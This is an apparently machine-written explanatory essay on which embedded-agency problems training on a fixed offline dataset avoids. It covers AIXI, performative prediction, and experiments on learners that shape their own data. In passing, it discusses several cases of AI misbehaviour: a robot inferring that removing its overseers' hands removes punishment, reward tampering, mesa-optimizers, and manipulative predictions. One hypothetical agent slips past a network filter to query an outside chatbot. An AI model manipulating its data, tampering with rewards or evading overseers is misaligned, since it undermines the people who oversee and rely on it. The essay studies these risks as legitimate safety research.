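# Which Embedded-Agency Problems Training on a Fixed Offline Dataset Avoids

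## The Cartesian boundary and training on a fixed dataset

Embedded agency is the set of difficulties that an agent faces because it is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. For example, a robot's computer sits in the same room as the things the robot moves, so a leaking pipe, a technician or the robot's own arm can change how the computer works. Most mathematical theories of rational choice ignore these difficulties and separate the agent from the world by a boundary that only incoming observations and outgoing actions can cross. This is called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

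Much of machine learning seems not to need this idealisation. Engineers collect a fixed set of examples and then adjust a model until it fits them. Nothing the model outputs during training can alter the examples, add new ones or change which ones are included. Such a learner resembles the detached observer of the theories fairly closely. Whether it therefore avoids the embedded-agency problems that arise for robots and game-playing systems depends on which problem is meant and on what "the learner" refers to.

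### AIXI and the anvil

The purest case of an agent behind a Cartesian boundary is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a mathematical standard for general intelligence. Nobody can run it, because it is uncomputable. It is a rule for choosing actions, and at step $k$ the rule is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

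The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The program takes a list of actions and returns a list of observations $o$ and rewards $r$. The formula excludes programs whose output doesn't match AIXI's experience so far. Each remaining program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so shorter programs count more. The left-hand part selects the action with the highest expected total reward through the last step $m$, assuming AIXI will also pick the best action at every later step.

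That assumption creates the boundary, because the later maximisations are in the formula itself, outside every $q$. A program can return any sequence of observations and rewards, including a black screen and zeros for ever, but no output can represent the event "from now on, something other than this formula picks the actions". In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist whose policy nothing in the environment can overwrite, then prove failures in a variant that models its own actions along with its percepts. They repeat the usual comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

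Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call that player Alexei. He sits outside his game, can hold all of it in his head, and never has to think about himself because he is not part of it. Their other character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve and is made of the same stuff as the rest of it. AIXI is like Alexei, and so are many other models of agents. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) calls a clean separation between agent and environment, with well-defined channels for actions and observations, the typical assumption of single-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

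The separation rules out events in which something in the environment changes or destroys the agent's computation. *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives the example of a psychedelic mushroom, which alters the computations a person thinks with, not just what the person sees. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes an agent that drops an anvil on its own head. The anvil smashes the agent's computing substrate, so its percepts stop and it never receives a percept of anvilness.

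*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sorts everything in a Cartesian set-up into four types: actions, observations, environmental states and internal states. The environment affects the agent's internal states only through observations, and the agent affects environmental states only through actions. A falling anvil or a power cut breaks the first restriction because it changes the agent's internal states directly. Heat from the agent's processor breaks the second because it warms the room without the agent taking any action.

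*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014), a dialogue between a critic and a fictional defender, considers what an AIXI-like robot would expect to happen if it dropped an anvil on itself. If the robot has spent its whole life in a laboratory, it will probably predict more laboratory after the impact. If it has learned about its camera, it might predict that smashing the camera will get the lens out of the way. The defender proposes to punish the robot a little each time it starts to lift the anvil. The critic answers that this teaches the robot what its trainers consider dangerous, and that the robot will also notice whose hands are near the punishment button and infer that without those hands there is no punishment. The defender then proposes to add a special "death" symbol to the outputs of the programs. The critic replies that for every program that reproduces the robot's history and then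 outputs a symbol it has never output before, there is a shorter one that reproduces the same history and carries on as usual.

One weakness in the argument, raised by a commenter under the dialogue, is that a single AIXI running on several machines in different places could observe what happens when one stops working and might learn to protect the rest. Bensinger conceded that his criticism is "very wrong" if AIXI starts without a conception of death and eventually arrives at one. But this could show at most that AIXI may come to behave as if anvils were dangerous. None of the programs among its hypotheses represents an anvil changing the rule that picks AIXI's actions.

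### Four groups of problems

Demski and Garrabrant describe four ways Emmy's situation differs from Alexei's. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of parts like those of everything else. They split the resulting problems into four groups but warn that the groups are entangled.

"Embedded Agency" starts with decision theory and gives a simple example. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it knows its own program well enough to know which bill it will take, the other choice has probability zero, and the expected value of that choice, computed by ordinary conditioning, is $0/0$. An agent that decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring has a worse problem. In one version, an agent that searches for long enough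 finds a valid proof that taking the ten would leave it with nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent takes the five, which makes "the agent takes the ten" false, and a false statement implies anything. Alexei avoids these problems because his choices are not facts inside the game he reasons about.

The problems that Demski and Garrabrant call embedded world-models arise because an agent is smaller than the world that contains it. An exact model of the building an agent stands in would have to include an exact model of the agent's memory, which contains the model of the building. As they write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head". The true world is therefore missing from the hypotheses the agent can consider, but many guarantees in learning theory rest on realizability, the assumption that the process generating the data is one of those hypotheses.

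Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds a successor more capable than itself. For example, a program that schedules a company's deliveries might write its own replacement. The old scheduler decides everything about the new one but cannot check its plans, because it cannot understand them. The new scheduler has to take its goals from the old one, which is less capable and may have stated them badly. A closely related problem is reward tampering, in which a system gains reward by changing the reward function, the function's inputs or the people who supply feedback.

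Subsystem alignment concerns conflict inside one agent. For example, an agent with the goal of saving the world might create a sub-agent whose only job is to make money. The sub-agent might then suggest plans that look like plans for making money but would destroy the world in order to make more of it. Sub-agents can also arise unintentionally, because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, any search over a space rich enough to contain agents may return one. Training a neural network is such a search, and it can produce a mesa-optimizer, which is a trained model that itself searches for ways to reach an objective. That objective may differ from the training objective.

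### What happens in a training run

Take an invented case. The statisticians of a central bank want to forecast which commercial banks will default. They have an archive of 12,000 rows, one for each bank and year from 1990 to 2018. In row $i$, the input $x_i$ holds figures from the bank's published accounts, such as its capital, its bad loans and the share of its deposits that no insurance covers. The outcome $y_i$ is 1 if the bank defaulted within the following twelve months and 0 if it did not. The statisticians close the archive at the start of 2020. In 2026 they begin to train a model on it, and the training program repeats five steps:

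1. It draws a row from the archive (in practice a batch of rows), in an order that a random number generator sets.
2. It runs the model, whose adjustable numbers are the parameters $\theta$, on the input, and gets a forecast $p = f_\theta(x_i)$.
3. It computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the forecast. A common choice is $-\ln p$ if the bank defaulted and $-\ln(1-p)$ if it survived.
4. It computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter would increase the loss, and moves every parameter a small step the other way: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
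5. It discards the forecast and draws the next row.

Suppose the row belongs to a bank that failed in 2009, and the model forecasts a 20 percent chance of default. The loss is $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$, and its gradient with respect to the log-odds of default is $p - y = -0.8$. If only the model's intercept is updated, a step size of 0.5 raises the log-odds by 0.4. The forecast rises to about 27 percent and the loss falls to about 1.30. The update has no effect on whether the bank failed in 2009.

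Over the whole run, the program is trying to minimise the average loss over $N$ recorded examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear only in the forecast, not in the inputs or outcomes. By contrast, a system that learns by trial and error has the objective $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$, the average reward $R$ over episodes $\tau$ that its own behaviour helps to bring about. The distribution $p_\theta$ depends on the parameters, so changing them changes which episodes happen.

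Next-word pretraining, the first stage in making a large language model, has exactly the form of $L(\theta)$. The input is text, the outcome is the next token (a word or a piece of one) in that text, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. A page of a thousand tokens supplies about a thousand examples. In each example, the model receives the actual preceding text and none of its own earlier guesses. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the same loss but uses a different dataset, in which the input is a request and the outcome is an answer that a person, or sometimes another model, wrote beforehand.

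Offline reinforcement learning fits less neatly. Each record contains a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a next state $s'$, and some other system or person chose the action. The simplest methods predict the recorded action from the state, sometimes with the total reward that followed as an extra input, so they use the objective above with new labels. Other methods learn a value function $Q_\theta(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward to expect after an action, by fitting it to the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, where $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. That target includes the learner's own estimate, so the "$y$" no longer comes entirely from the dataset. The records themselves are still fixed, because changing the parameters doesn't add or delete transitions or alter their rewards, and in that respect offline reinforcement learning is like the other two.

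Few of today's AI agents are built by training on a fixed dataset alone. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how engineers usually build them. They first train a predictor, mostly on passive traces of human activity such as text and code, then tune it further, sometimes by reinforcement learning from interaction, and then surround it with software that lets it act. The fixed-dataset objective describes one stage of this process.

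### The claim at its strongest

People have long held that this kind of training keeps a system safe. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* criticises a proposal to limit AI to supervised and unsupervised learning and to treat the result as a mathematical function from data to outputs, like a logistic regression but far more complex. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin argues for a related philosophical view, that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and systems trained by supervised learning are not, because only reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's effects on later inputs.

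*False assumptions and leaky abstractions in machine learning and AI safety* argues that embedded-agency problems arise because the notion of agency in reinforcement learning is a leaky abstraction, a simplification that doesn't fully match reality. Most research doesn't encounter this mismatch because it uses a fixed dataset, split at random into training and test sets, which "trivially" enforces the usual assumptions.

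The most developed current version comes from work on Scientist AI, a design for a system that estimates probabilities and pursues no outcomes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses the worry that a capable predictor might learn to influence the world it models. It argues that manipulating the collection of future data would not be rewarded in the current run, because that run trains on a fixed dataset. Checkpoint selection, the choice among saved versions of the model, must also depend only on measurements from the fixed data. Otherwise, engineers could let the model's effects on the world influence selection by keeping whichever version had the ones they liked best. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with how developers train current frontier models, and adds that the predictor can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing the change does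 nothing for its training objective.

In its strongest form, the claim is that AIXI's boundary is an assumption that any physical machine will violate, while the forecaster's boundary during training follows from the order of events. The last outcome in the archive was settled by the end of 2019 and the parameters were initialised in 2026, so the forecaster cannot affect the outcomes it is trained on. It also has less contact with the world than Alexei, who at least holds a controller. A learner on a fixed dataset is more like someone who watches recordings of finished games and guesses the next frame. If the problems of embedded agency come from an agent's actions affecting its inputs, its rewards or its own workings, then a learner whose outputs are used only to calculate a loss should be free of them.

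This is a good argument, and one can check its main premise by comparing dates. But the dates only show that the premise holds for the rows of the dataset, and the four groups of problems concern much more than the rows. The parameters are stored in the memory of a physical machine that is running now, the dataset describes a world far larger than the model, and the search over parameters is as open-ended as any other.

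### Removed, unexercised or still present

When the training data is fixed, a difficulty can fall into one of three categories. It is removed if it cannot arise in training because the causal path it needs does not exist. Anyone who claims that a difficulty is removed should be able to name that path and show where it is broken.

A difficulty is unexercised if it never comes up in training, so that training neither rewards nor penalises any way of handling it. To test for this, imagine two models that give the same outputs on all $N$ recorded inputs but behave differently when the difficulty comes up. $L(\theta)$ is the same for both, so the objective favours neither, and which one training produces depends on the model's architecture, its starting parameters and the biases of the training algorithm.

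A difficulty is still present if the learner faces it even while its data is fixed. We should then be able to identify it within the training run, as an error the learner cannot eliminate or a guarantee that fails.

"Removed" and "unexercised" are easy to confuse because the difficulty leaves no trace in the loss in either case, but they support different conclusions. "Removed" describes only the training run. If the finished model then meets the difficulty in use, its training has given it no practice, so "unexercised" is the accurate word for the model even though "removed" was correct for the run.

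Each verdict therefore has to specify whether it applies to the training algorithm or the trained model. The training algorithm is the five-step loop, and it ends when the loop stops. The trained model is the function $f_\theta$ with its parameters frozen, and it will accept an input from anywhere. Good behaviour in the loop does not guarantee good behaviour in the function. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that the training signal does not reward manipulation, but it separately considers the objection that an inner optimizer might emerge and pursue goals that the outer objective never rewarded.

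The pipeline surrounds both. It consists of the people and machines that compile the archive, choose which version of the model to keep, build software around it, act on its outputs and collect the next archive. In *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, the surrounding software writes the model's prompts, stores its memory, carries out its tool calls and feeds back the results. The "cut" is the interface between the model and that software. It runs through the inside of an artificial agent, whereas the Cartesian boundary runs around the outside, and it can exist however engineers trained the model. The pipeline may also create a feedback loop that spans more than one training run. For example, in *why simulator ais want to be active inference ais*, a language model produces a good explanation of a formula, people learn it from a chatbot and put it into papers and blogs, and the next training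 run picks it up from there. Each dataset in this example can stay fixed throughout its own run.

The central bank's forecaster has an algorithm, a model and a pipeline. The algorithm finishes running by the end of 2026. The model is a function from a bank's accounts to a probability. The pipeline includes the clerks who compiled the archive and the statisticians who chose among the saved versions. From 2027 it also includes the public, because the central bank publishes the forecasts every Monday so that depositors can judge where to keep their money.

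During training, each forecast was used only to compute a loss. Now people read the forecasts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the term performative prediction for a prediction that influences the probability of the outcome it predicts. Suppose a published forecast gives a mid-sized bank a 27 percent chance of default. The bank has enough capital to get through an ordinary year, but not enough cash to repay a third of its depositors in a week. No row in the archive describes a bank whose depositors had read a forecast from this model. If enough of this bank's depositors withdraw their money within the week, it defaults, and the clerks enter it in the next archive with $y = 1$.

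## Whether the learner can influence its training data

The bank that defaulted after its depositors read the forecast will have a row in the next archive, but the model's 2026 outputs could not have added one to the archive on which the statisticians trained the model. Theorists who study models that affect their own data represent this difference with a single term in their loss function.

### A loss whose data reacts to the model

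Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of examples that arrive after someone deploys a model with parameters $\theta$. The expected loss of the deployed model is then

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is one example, such as a bank's accounts together with its outcome. The parameters appear twice. Inside the brackets they determine how good the forecast is for a given bank, and under the expectation sign they determine which banks and outcomes turn up at all. Izzo and colleagues give each role its own symbol, $L(\theta_1,\theta_2) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_2)}[\ell(z;\theta_1)]$, so that the gradient splits into two parts:

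$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = \nabla_1\mathcal{L} + \nabla_2\mathcal{L}$$

The term $\nabla_1\mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss changes with the forecasts when the data is held fixed, and $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$ measures how it changes with the data when the forecasts are held fixed. A learner that follows $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$ downhill makes the data easier to predict.

Suppose the statisticians stop changing the archive before training starts. Then $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same distribution $\mathcal{D}$ for every $\theta$, so $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$ is zero. Only $\nabla_1\mathcal{L}$ remains, and for $N$ recorded rows it is the ordinary gradient that the training loop computes. However capable the model is, no setting of $\theta$ can lower the training loss by causing a bank run, even if the model represents bank runs perfectly.

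A toy problem from the same paper shows how much the missing term matters. The model is a single number $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, the loss on an example $z$ is $z\theta$, and the average of the data is $a_1\theta + a_0$, so the data depends on the model. With $a_0 = 1$ and $a_1 = 2$, the full loss is $2\theta^2 + \theta$, which is lowest at $\theta = -1/4$. An engineer who gathers data, treats it as fixed, takes a small gradient step and repeats will instead settle at $\theta = -1/2$. If she minimises the loss completely on each batch before gathering the next, $\theta$ keeps jumping between $-1$ and $1$.

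Izzo and colleagues regard this as a defect. Their algorithm, performative gradient descent, estimates $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$ from how the data moved after earlier deployments and adds it back to the update. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models do well on the distribution that those models induce. A lender could reasonably want this, but an update that follows the whole gradient favours parameters that make customers easier to predict, as well as parameters that predict them better. Anyone worried about manipulation would therefore prefer to leave $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$ out.

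### Absent incentives and hidden ones

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, named the phenomenon and tested which learning algorithms exploit it. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's input distribution caused by the learner's own outputs. Their main example is a news recommender that engineers score on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better, but also by driving away readers who are hard to predict or gradually simplifying the remaining readers' tastes. Krueger and colleagues don't think such shifts are always bad. For example, designers of a collision alarm want its warnings to change how people drive so that the predicted collisions don't happen.

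They describe incentives with four terms. An incentive for a behaviour is *absent* if the behaviour would not improve performance, and present if it would. A present incentive is *hidden* from a learner if the learner would not pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with ample capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner has *pursued* the incentive only if it behaves that way. On the news site, the incentive to drive readers away is present if some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. A training rule that considers only the current click may hide this incentive, while a manager who runs twenty recommenders and copies the most accurate one every month may reveal it. Even then, a recommender might never pursue it, because working out which articles put off which readers could be too hard.

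Krueger and colleagues class supervised learning on independent samples from a fixed distribution as a case where the incentive is absent. Elsewhere in the paper, they list offline training among the common ways of *hiding* incentives and warn that it may be brittle. The two descriptions are compatible because they concern different measures of performance. The incentive is absent if performance means loss on the closed archive, since no forecast can reduce that loss by changing what depositors do. It is present if performance means accuracy next year, when depositors are reading the forecasts, and training on the archive merely keeps it from shaping the model. That protection ends if someone feeds next year's results back into training.

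The difference between an absent incentive and a hidden one matters because changing the training algorithm can cause a hidden incentive to influence the learner, even if the loss function stays the same, but can't create an incentive where none exists.

Training on a fixed dataset prevents the training algorithm from influencing its own training data. The parameters still affect the model's outputs, but those outputs can't affect later training examples. The dataset doesn't test how the trained model would behave if its outputs could change its next input.

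### Why gradient descent would barely reward manipulation

Some systems train on data that their outputs can affect, but they may not learn to exploit this. Demski argues in *Partial Agency* that supervised learning does little to reinforce such behavior, because of how gradient descent assigns credit.

Suppose a network answers a series of questions and its answer to one question can change a later one. A strange answer now slightly lowers accuracy but makes a later question much easier. When the network answers the easy question correctly, the gradient strengthens the parameters that produced the correct answer, but not specifically those that made the question easy. The gradient on the earlier question already pushed against those parameters. Other parts of the network may answer the easy question equally well without having helped make it easy. Demski compares these parts to parasites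 because they benefit from the strange answer without being penalized for it. Over many updates, the manipulative pattern should therefore lose influence.

He also describes this as a "stop-gradient". The parameters affect the loss in two ways, through the quality of each answer and through the influence of one answer on later questions, and training passes the gradient through only the first. In the notation of Izzo and colleagues, gradient descent on incoming examples follows $\nabla_1\mathcal{L}$ and drops $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$, even though $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$ isn't zero. Reinforcement learning usually keeps some of the second effect, because it credits an action with rewards that arrive several steps later.

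Demski calls the argument a rough intuition and asks whether anyone can formalise it. He also points out a gap in it. If the same parameters both cause the easy question and exploit it, they get the credit for exploiting it as well as the penalty for causing it. He thinks this arrangement is fragile in an ordinary network, but a mesa-optimizer could be an exception, since all the gradients would pass through one coherent structure that few competing patterns could exploit.

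*Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* raises a different objection, that manipulation might arise even if training doesn't reward it. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the wider context, and a belief about the context is also a belief about many later words. Suppose a capable system considers some later text unlikely, then infers that outputting a certain prediction would cause that text to appear. It should raise its estimate for the later text. If it lowers the probability of the prediction instead, it has chosen an output partly for its effects. The loss doesn't favour this mistake, which would be a by-product of reasoning habits that usually help. A commenter on the post accepted that this could happen in principle but answered that gradient descent discourages any locally wrong output, even one that would improve later accuracy. The reply is convincing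 about which way training pushes the model, but it doesn't show that the error never occurs. On a fixed dataset, the error also brings no benefit, because the later text stays the same whatever the model predicts.

### The experiments of 2020

Krueger and colleagues built two tiny environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which algorithms leave the incentive hidden. In each one, the learner can sacrifice something now to make its next step easier, and it passes if it doesn't make that trade.

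The supervised test has no inputs. At every step the learner predicts two numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected loss on the current step. The variance of $y_2$ is always 1, but the variance of $y_1$ is $\sigma^2$ in one hidden state and zero in the other. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for $y_2$, the next step will be in the state where $y_1$ is always zero. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on the current step and reduces it by $\sigma^2$ on the next, so it lowers the total when $\sigma^2$ is larger than 0.25.

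Plain gradient descent passes this test. The expected error on $y_2$ is $1 + \hat y_2^{\,2}$, where $\hat y_2$ is the prediction, so at $\hat y_2 = 0.5$ the gradient is 1 and pushes the prediction back towards zero. The reduction in error occurs on $y_1$, but the two predictions are separate parameters in this test, so the error on $y_1$ contributes nothing to the update of $\hat y_2$. This is Demski's argument in its simplest form, but the separate parameters also limit the evidence, because a network that computed both predictions from shared weights would be a harder test.

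Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. After every $T$ steps, it scores them, replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent, and randomly perturbs settings such as the learning rate. The loss function stayed the same, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners now often failed, predicting more than 0.5 for $y_2$. The copying step explains the difference. The gradient adjusts each parameter based only on the error that parameter produced, but copying preserves all the parameters of a learner that scores well. A learner that predicted more than 0.5 for $y_2$ on the previous step has an easier $y_1$ on this one, so it scores well and the parameter that made $y_1$ easy is copied with the rest.

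The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. If it cooperated last time, it gets a reward of 1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. If it defected last time, it gets $-1/2$ for defecting and $-1$ for cooperating. Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward at the current step, but an agent that always defects averages $-1/2$ a step, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The discount factor is zero, so future rewards have no weight and an agent that works as intended should defect.

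REINFORCE, a standard algorithm that raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward that followed them, learned to defect. Adding population-based training produced cooperation, again mostly with large populations and short intervals. This happened even at $T = 1$, which was unexpected because the outer procedure then scores agents on a single step and has no longer horizon. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so cooperating is correlated with higher rewards. Control experiments supported both this explanation and the one based on a longer horizon. When REINFORCE replaced population-based training as the outer procedure and maximised total reward over the interval, cooperation appeared only for $T$ greater than 1.

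One experiment isolated the effect of correlation by removing the outer procedure and using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. The agent took the action with the higher estimate most of the time and a random one otherwise. It therefore tended to repeat its previous action, so in its records cooperation mostly followed cooperation and defection mostly followed defection. This made the estimated rewards for the two actions similar, although cooperation gives less reward at any given step. In three of the five runs in the paper's main text, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 percent of the time.

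The appendix makes that result look weaker. Q-learning failed to learn to defect in ten of thirty runs, and only when the experimenters started it in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of having defected and lost. These failures persisted in longer runs of 50,000 steps. The experiment shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but it gives little idea of how often such behaviour would fail to appear in other settings.

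Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy they call context swapping, which rotates the learners through copies of the environment so that when one learner makes the next step easier, a different learner benefits. With context swapping, the results on both unit tests were close to those without population-based training, and Q-learning passed every time. With only ten learners and $T = 1$, the learners still cooperated on up to about 20 percent of moves.

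Their third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests the site served badly visited less often. Each recommender was a small neural network. Population-based training made the predictions more accurate sooner, but it also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the site. The extra shift appeared only among learners that were more than 60 percent accurate; below that, population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. Context swapping didn't help here. The experimenters built some shift into every run and measured how much population-based training added. They call the environment an extremely crude representation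 of reality.

None of these failures could occur on a fixed dataset. If $\hat y_2$ did not affect the next state in the supervised test, predicting zero for both numbers would be best over any number of steps. Population-based training would then select only for good predictions and luck.

The results date from 2020 and concern learners far smaller than a language model. *AI Alignment* (2023), a broad survey, lists auto-induced distributional shift as one of its two main challenges under distribution shift, but it did not replicate the experiments. In *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs*, one of the original experimenters proposes running the prisoner's-dilemma test on pretrained language models. The experimenter expects pretraining to produce something like a consequence-blind predictor, which ignores every effect of its prediction when choosing it. The proposal gives no results and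 acknowledges obstacles. The unit test evaluates learning algorithms, so it is unclear how to tell an already trained model what its goal is. A model that cooperates may also just be imitating the far-sighted people in its training text. One suggestion in the discussion is to run the test in an invented language, different enough from the training text to make imitation less likely.

### Which stages of training have fixed data

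For most stages of training, whether the learner can influence its data depends on when the examples were created. *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* defines an interactive environment as one where a system's inputs depend on its earlier outputs or internal states, and says that ordinary language-model training isn't one. The documents were downloaded before training, and the model's guesses don't affect the order in which they arrive.

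| Stage | What the examples are | Can the current parameters change them during the run? | Incentive to shift the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pretraining | Text that developers downloaded beforehand | No | Absent |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Requests with answers that people or models wrote beforehand | No | Absent |
| Preference tuning on stored pairs | Pairs of answers with a recorded choice between them | No | Absent within the round |
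| Offline reinforcement learning | Recorded states, actions, rewards and next states | No, although the fitting target can change with the learner's estimates | Absent for the records |
| Online reinforcement learning with tools | Episodes that the current model generates, including the results of its tool calls | Yes | Present, and normally revealed within an episode |
| Selection among runs | Scores of competing models | No on a fixed test set; yes if the scores come from live use | Absent on a fixed test set; present with live scores |
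| Retraining on a web that holds earlier models' text | A new snapshot of the web | No, but earlier models' parameters helped to shape it | Absent within each run |

Preference tuning is easy to misclassify because some versions train on stored answers and others on new answers from the current model. In the stored version, a person or another model has already compared two answers to each request, and training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. An earlier version of the same model may well have written both answers, but then the data depend on old parameters, which the current update can't change. If developers instead use the comparisons to train a scoring model, and the current model writes new answers for it to score, the examples depend on the current parameters and the stage belongs with online reinforcement learning.

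In offline reinforcement learning, value-function methods fit a target that depends partly on the learner's own estimates, so the learner could in principle reduce its fitting error by moving the target. Common implementations prevent this with a stop-gradient, which treats the target as a constant when computing the gradient.

Even with a closed archive, the training software can let the model affect which rows count. Suppose the central bank's statisticians suspect clerical errors and have the training program discard the 1 percent of rows with the highest current loss. The rows themselves don't change, but which 120 are discarded now depends on $\theta$. A forecaster that is very poor on 120 difficult banks and slightly better on the rest would have a lower loss after filtering than one that handles all 12,000 tolerably. Gradient descent on the remaining rows doesn't directly push the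 model towards this, so the incentive is hidden, but it would show up if the statisticians compared several runs by their loss after filtering. They can avoid the problem by choosing the rows before training, or by comparing the runs on rows that no model has filtered.

A selection procedure can also fail on a fixed dataset if something corrupts the recorded loss, but that failure occurs through the machine and doesn't change the data.

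In online reinforcement learning with tools, developers intend the training data to depend on the model's current parameters. A model that opens the right file gets better inputs for its next step, and developers want training to reinforce that. But the same tool access also lets the model improve its inputs in unwanted ways, and the access can be broader than they intended. For example, if an agent found a way past a network filter during training and queried an outside chatbot, the chatbot's replies would become part of the episodes that the agent learns from.

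### Why developers open the channel

Fixed data removes a whole class of incentives, but even cautious developers don't use it exclusively. The reason, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that some examples teach a learner far more than others, so a system that can choose its examples will usually learn faster than one that takes whatever an archive contains.

The simplest case is finding a cutoff on a line from 0 to 1, where points below the cutoff have one label and points above it have another. With randomly chosen points, locating the cutoff to within about a thousandth takes on the order of a thousand labels. A learner that picks the points can request the label at the midpoint of the remaining interval each time and needs about ten. In general, picking the points reduces the number of labels from the order of $1/\varepsilon$ to the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where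 $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error. Few real problems allow so large a reduction, but the same reasoning applies to them, because most random points lie far from the boundary and add almost no information about where it is.

The essay's other reason is that archives are incomplete. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so their records seldom show what happens after one. A dataset of random robot-arm movements might contain no successful grips, but a robot that can keep trying, building on what nearly worked, will eventually produce some. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict moves in human games, then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, which took it into positions the human games had never reached.

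A learner can also influence its training data less directly, without controlling a robot. *Self supervised learning and manipulative predictions* describes a hypothetical case in which people ask a system to fill in the name of a promising material for solar cells, then train it on journal articles about whichever material it names. The system's guess determines its next training data, although nobody involved would think of this as letting the system act.

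Most of the essay's examples come from 2016 to 2019, and it underrates what training on a static dataset can achieve. It says that a system without actions "cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps", but pretraining on static text has since produced very capable language models. Still, its economic prediction looks sound. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes self-evolving language-model systems that help produce their own supervision by influencing which prompts and responses they generate and retain, so $\mathcal{D}$ depends on $\theta$ by design.

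### Retraining and model collapse

Retraining can also create feedback between runs, even if the dataset is fixed during each one. The central bank's 2026 forecaster affects depositors, depositors affect banks, and in 2030 the statisticians train a new forecaster on an archive that includes the results. The first forecaster has then changed the second's training data, although no update in either run contains a $\nabla_2\mathcal{L}$ term.

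The result of many such rounds depends on how strongly the world reacts. The process may settle at a performatively stable point, where the model is already the best one for the data its deployment produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. A stable point is not necessarily the best one. In the toy problem above, the stable point was $\theta = -1/2$, but the best value was $-1/4$. If the world reacts too strongly, the process may never settle.

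*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists several ways earlier predictions can affect later data. A prediction may change the outcome, the characteristics of the person it concerns, or which outcomes are observed. For example, a lender that uses a model to grant loans learns only whether the approved applicants repaid. In extreme cases, a group shrinks each round until it vanishes from the training data. In the central bank's case, a type of small bank might close down after a few years of bad forecasts, leaving no data on such banks for training the next model.

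Retraining can also hide the damage. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on how well a model generalises when its predictions affect a sample, the wider population, or both. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as the model predicted while the population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the sample but fails on everyone else. They find a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it, but also that retraining on samples distorted by the predictions can improve the generalisation guarantees.

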